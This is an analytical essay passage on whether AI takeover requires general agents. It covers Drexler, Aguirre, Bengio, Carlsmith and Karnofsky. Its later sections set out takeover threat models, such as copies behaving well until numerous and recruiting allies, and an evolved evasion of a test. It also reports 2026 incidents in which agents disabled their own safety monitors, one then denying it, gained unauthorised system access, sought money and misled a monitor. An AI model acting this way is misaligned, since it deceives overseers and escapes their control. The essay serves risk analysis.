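In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler correctly points out, in support of his view, that systems with many components have become dominant and that even products companies call "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks. Most of a model's learning also still happens centrally, at its developer, as he expected.

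He was wrong about the parts, as he partly conceded in 2023. A few general models now power many of the services, so a service with a narrow job often contains a model with broad abilities. Any limit on its task now comes from instructions and permissions rather than from what the system can do.

Drexler's claim that general agents would offer no compelling value also looks weaker than it did. OpenAI's researchers, for example, said they would give up a substantial part of their computing power to keep their coding agents. Those agents mostly do bounded tasks, so they could count as services in Drexler's sense. But the tasks have grown from minutes to hours and days, and the longer a task takes, the more decisions the agent makes before anyone checks its work.

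His critics made mistakes too. Ngo thought the most likely route to general intelligence was agents that learned by acting fairly freely in simulated worlds, but the broadest systems learned mainly from text. Shah was right about end-to-end training but wrong to expect services to cover most tasks before general models arrived. Gwern was mostly right about what customers would want, but wrong that a system would need to act to learn a great deal.

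### Doing without general agents by choice

Even if the market favours general agents, people might still decide not to build them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He objects to systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would allow systems with any two of these properties, under careful management, and calls them "Tool AI".

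Aguirre's proposal would allow AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow, and an auction bot, which acts autonomously but does only one thing. It would also allow a very knowledgeable system that answers questions and takes no actions. Limited parts could be combined into a highly capable whole, as long as people could follow and control what it did. The proposal is therefore close to Drexler's picture, but Aguirre would enforce it with law and limits on computing power.

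*Engineering the future*, the chapter on what people should build instead, proposes two kinds of control. People should make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its developers should have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate, as engineers already do in other safety-critical industries. For some properties, such as a working off-switch, Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof. Such proofs are now possible only for short programs, but AI that is good at proofs could extend them to longer ones.

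A contributor to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests a simpler safeguard. Software compresses each new input and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction is a sign that the input is unlike anything in the training data, so control passes to a simpler system that people trust. In a self-driving car, that system might only keep to the lane or brake.

Aguirre thinks people would keep nearly all the benefits of AI if they waited to build AGI until it was safe. Biologists and chemists would have powerful tools, and the AI industry would still be enormous. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that people could still enjoy the benefits of AGI later, whereas a disaster might be permanent.

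The argument for waiting to build AGI leaves out the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year, so even a short delay would mean many avoidable deaths if AGI could quickly cure most diseases. Such quick cures are doubtful because clinical trials are slow. Waiting would therefore probably cause fewer deaths than a comparison between AGI and no AGI suggests, though it could still cause millions.

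Aguirre does not claim that Tool AI would be safe, since it could still help people make weapons, spread manipulation and displace a great many workers. His answer to whether society could manage these problems is "a clear...maybe", but he argues that more powerful systems would make this harder.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI, proposes a "Scientist AI" with very broad knowledge but no agency. It would have no lasting goals and would not try to change the world. The system would have two parts, one that proposes theories to explain the available data and one that uses them to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their outputs. If asked whether a drug will work, for instance, the system would weigh several explanations of the disease and give a probability.

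They think such a system could speed up science, including medicine, and help researchers find out whether safe agents are possible at all. But people would lose the ability to hand over a whole project. A Scientist AI could suggest the most informative experiment, but somebody else would have to run the laboratory, found the company or repair the software.

### The objection from competition

Gwern's argument applies to both proposals. A company that sells answers will lose customers to one that does the work. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies deliberately make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that training models to solve harder problems tends to make them act like agents, even where engineers would prefer a docile tool.

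A ban on agents would also be hard to enforce if tools remained legal. Someone could ask a tool which action would best achieve a goal, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. The better the tool, the more dangerous the resulting agent would be. *LLMs as a planning overhang* therefore considers the opposite policy of speeding up research on agents and slowing the development of tools that are good at planning, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That would have made more sense before 2023, since strong planners and agents built on them are now both in wide use.

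Aguirre replies that no country can win the race, because one that built a superintelligent agent to dominate its rivals would lose power to the agent. *Keep the Future Human* announces a later essay by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, on this argument. If governments believed this argument, each would have a reason to hold back even without trusting the others. But they would have to believe it about the next system, not only about some future superintelligence, and each step from the agents of 2026 to slightly better ones brings an obvious advantage and little obvious danger.

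Limits on computing power would help for a while, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. In the closing chapter of his essay, Aguirre argues that limits would hold AI's general capability at about the human level and require less international cooperation than people might think. But AI is becoming more efficient. If it improves 2.5-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, then after five years a fixed limit would allow systems that today would need almost a hundred times as much computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Aguirre expects companies to respond to the limits by making small models better, which would make the limits lose their effect sooner.

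One use of Scientist AI is less exposed to competition. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. A company could sell the guardrail with its agents, and might do so to avoid lawsuits or satisfy insurers. The check would take time and money, so companies would be tempted to skip it where speed matters most. But the delay would come from a machine rather than a person, so Gwern's argument for removing people from decisions applies much less strongly.

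## Does losing control to AI require a general agent?

Aguirre and Bengio want people to do without general agents for now, largely because such agents might take control of the world and keep it. This is the catastrophe most often said to require AGI. It involves an AI that acts to gain power and prevents people from taking it back, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose influence because institutions stop needing them.

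*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument for the danger of losing control to AI step by step, without assuming AGI. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

### Three conditions

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
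- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of an objective, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power, for example from getting more computers or preventing a shutdown.

Skill at a few tasks may be enough to meet the first condition, and many smaller systems working together can also meet it. The second condition, agency, is fairly easy to meet. AlphaGo meets it because it plans its moves with a model of the game, while a system that only writes a business plan on request does not.

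Strategic awareness requires broad knowledge more than broad ability. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only the Go board. A system needs to represent facts such as that it runs on computers, that people can switch those computers off, and that money buys more of them. Language models learn such facts from ordinary text, so a model could meet all three conditions and still fail at many everyday tasks. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold and accepts that some systems above it would pose little threat.

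### From a wrong goal to a reason for seeking power

The argument also requires the system to have a goal its designers did not intend, which training can easily produce. When developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

Most wrong goals would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages the electricity for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goal, supplies only one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers could correct it. It would be far worse if the AI broke into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped the engineers from replacing it. Either step would help with almost any goal, because a system can achieve more with extra resources and can't achieve anything once it is turned off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

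AIs have learned a simple form of resource-seeking in a game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded one team of AIs for staying hidden and the other for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though neither was rewarded for it. This shows that controlling resources is useful for other goals, but not that the AIs had anything like a plan to gain power.

One objection is that most people have goals but do not spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people would devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, a weak AI surrounded by safeguards has little to gain from seeking power, and its incentive grows as its skills improve. He admits that training might produce systems that never consider such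 plans. That would remove much of the danger, but the system would have to understand how power would help it and consistently ignore this.

### How much could a narrower system do?

To take over, an AI would have to gain resources, resist correction and overcome human opposition. Software with no intelligence has done some of this. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, spread to millions of computers and blocked their security updates. Every day it generated 250 web addresses where it would look for new instructions, so defenders registered the addresses first. Its makers then released a version that generated 50,000 a day. The worm gained a great deal of computing power, but it relied on its makers to adapt it when defenders responded.

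Carlsmith describes an experiment in which very simple programs evolved to resist correction. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from copying ever faster, he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. The organisms had only narrow abilities and did not plan. They evolved to evade the test because, over many generations, the mutants it detected were deleted.

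Overcoming opposition is much harder for a narrow system, because people can respond outside the field it attacks in. They can disconnect a network to stop a hacker, or close borders to stop a disease. Carlsmith notes that an AI skilled at one kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion or strategy, could be as useful as a general system for curing cancer and much less dangerous. He still thinks that specialised systems could do enormous damage, for instance if one controlled automated weapons, though such damage would not by itself amount to lasting control.

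Lasting control also requires the AI's computers to keep running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people do much of the work of providing these. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. To stay in control, an AI would need either robots that could run a large part of the economy or many people willing to work for it.

| Stage | One specialised system | A group of limited systems | An uneven general model |
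|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining resources | possible through hacking or trading | possible if the gains serve a common purpose | possible on a small scale now |
| Resisting correction | possible in a few fixed ways | harder to switch off, but members may expose one another | possible for a while, as some 2026 incidents suggest |
| Overcoming opposition and staying in control | very unlikely | possible if the group covers nearly all the necessary work | unlikely while people can exploit its gaps |

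### Can numbers replace superhuman skill?

Many accounts of an AI takeover involve a machine far more intelligent than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough for a takeover if there were very many of them. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down human civilisation using only the internet.

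AI copies could be numerous because training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

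Estimates based on today's language models give a much smaller population at first. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as generating one of the same length. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the same amount of computation could generate 45 trillion. An AI worker producing ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year would generate 72 million, so 45 trillion tokens would be enough for about 600,000 workers for a year. That is far more than any company's research staff, but far fewer than the human population. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's main estimate, the same chips could run 300 million workers after about seven years.

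People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs might avoid this by behaving well until they were numerous, recruiting human allies, and acquiring property in those allies' names. The AIs would not need to defeat every army immediately. A group with enough weapons to inflict heavy losses on any attacker could survive, as many small countries do, and continue to grow.

His argument doesn't require superhuman skill, but it does require breadth, because each copy must be able to do more or less any job that a person could do from a computer. A hundred million copies of a chess program would not be a threat because they could only play chess. In this essay he assumes, without explaining why, that the AIs would turn against people and cooperate with one another, so that he can show what would follow.

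### Does a bounded task remove the motive?

Drexler disputes the motive for seeking power. He accepts that many goals provide one, but only if they are open-ended. He argues that an ideal AI translator would have no use for money or self-preservation, however intelligent it became. As long as training penalises waste and side effects, further training would also remove irrelevant planning, much as designing a car for racing removes its ability to carry a busload of passengers.

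A goal can be narrow in subject and still set no limit on the resources used to pursue it. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out to Drexler that playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machines, while finding a good move within a minute could not. Drexler's example of a dangerous goal is to maximise the money in certain bank accounts. An AI with that goal and internet access could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

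A time limit helps, but less as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent does 10 units of work an hour, and could double its speed by first spending five hours gaining control of more computers. On an eight-hour task, it would do 80 units without the detour and 60 with it. On a 40-hour task, it would do 400 units without the detour and 700 with it. The detour is worthwhile on any task longer than ten hours. If a more skilled agent needed only half an hour to get the computers, the detour would be worthwhile on any task longer than one hour.

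Carlsmith therefore thinks short-term goals would help but doubts that people will rely on them, because people want AI to run factories, companies and long scientific projects. Companies can divide such projects into short tasks, as Drexler recommends, but competition favours agents that need less supervision. Even so, an agent that takes over computers to finish a week's work has no reason to keep them once the work is done, so a permanent takeover requires a goal that lasts longer than the task.

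### When do separate systems act as one?

Drexler's second reply is that a collection of AI services is not a single agent. People can ask one service to check another's work, or take their request to a competing service. Deceiving them would take the cooperation of every system involved, because one honest critic could expose the deception. These checks work much less well if the systems are copies of one model, because copies share blind spots.

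Karnofsky's population of copies is therefore close to the worst case for Drexler's safeguard. But copies share a purpose only if their goal concerns the world as a whole. If each copy's goal is just to finish its own task, the copies have different goals and may compete for the same computers.

Separate systems can also form an agent by design. Different systems can supply different components of agency, such as a goal, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive with systems that together pursue profit, though none does so alone. One system proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on profits, a third predicts whether people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for others.

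*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) considers advanced AI as a population instead of a single system. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson doubts that there is a sharp boundary between the two. He suggests imagining every cable between two sets of computers being cut. If both sides keep working towards goals, there was more than one AI. By this test, Carlsmith's automated chief executive is a single agent, because the system that proposes plans achieves nothing without the other systems. The programs of two rival trading firms would be two agents.

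Drexler accepts that services could become an agent, by design or by accident, but he expects researchers to see many smaller failures first and learn from them. His argument is therefore good evidence that having many capable systems does not automatically lead to a takeover, but it gives no assurance about what people will build from those systems.

In the discussion of his essay, Ngo says that extreme agency is an important part of the main argument for risk, so reducing it should make AI safer if nothing else changes. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replies that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe, whether or not they are highly agentic. They partly have different dangers in mind, because Wei Dai also worries that people's values could become corrupted, which could happen without any AI taking control. Ngo's claim is more convincing when the danger is a takeover.

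### What agents did in 2026

Agents that fall short of AGI have already exceeded their instructions. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have applied that instruction too broadly when it switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

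Other incidents happened during safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems. Anthropic later examined four incidents involving its own models. The models' instructions described a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. They gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

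To complete the exercise, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, looked for money to pay for a service it needed and opened an online account. This is a modest real example of a model seeking resources as a means to another goal, even on a bounded task. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of the monitoring systems that Anthropic later tested on the incident. In a recreation of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

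This is still far from a takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A search of about 481 million records found no other case of similar or greater severity, although only about 2% of the records showed any sign of internet access. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

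In separate case studies, Anthropic describes models that pursued goals against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague. These cases are closer to Carlsmith's argument because the goals did not come from the task. But a takeover would require many copies to pursue such a goal for months or years while people tried to stop them.

AI agents in 2026 arguably come close to meeting all three Carlsmith conditions. They are excellent at hacking, can plan for many hours and know what computers and money are useful for. But they lack a shared, lasting goal and the range of abilities needed to survive a determined human response.

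### Agency, breadth and skill

The risk of losing control to AI depends most on agency, and above all on whether the system pursues a goal that outlasts any one task. A broad and highly skilled system without such a goal could help people do terrible things, but it would not try to stay in control after they stopped using it.

Breadth of ability largely determines whether an AI's attempt to take control could succeed. The AI would have to counter the many ways people can respond to an attack and, if it won, keep power stations and chip factories running. It would not need all the necessary abilities itself if other systems and people working towards its goal had the rest. Superhuman skill matters least, because large numbers of less skilled AIs can partly make up for it. Skill can't be too low, though, since a million poor hackers may all fail to break a defence that one excellent hacker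 could.

Agency is also the easiest of the three to add, since a short program can turn a capable tool into an agent and a user can give it an open-ended goal in one sentence. Adding the missing physical abilities would take longer. At the end of 2026, the gaps in AI's abilities are therefore probably better protection against a takeover than its lack of lasting goals.
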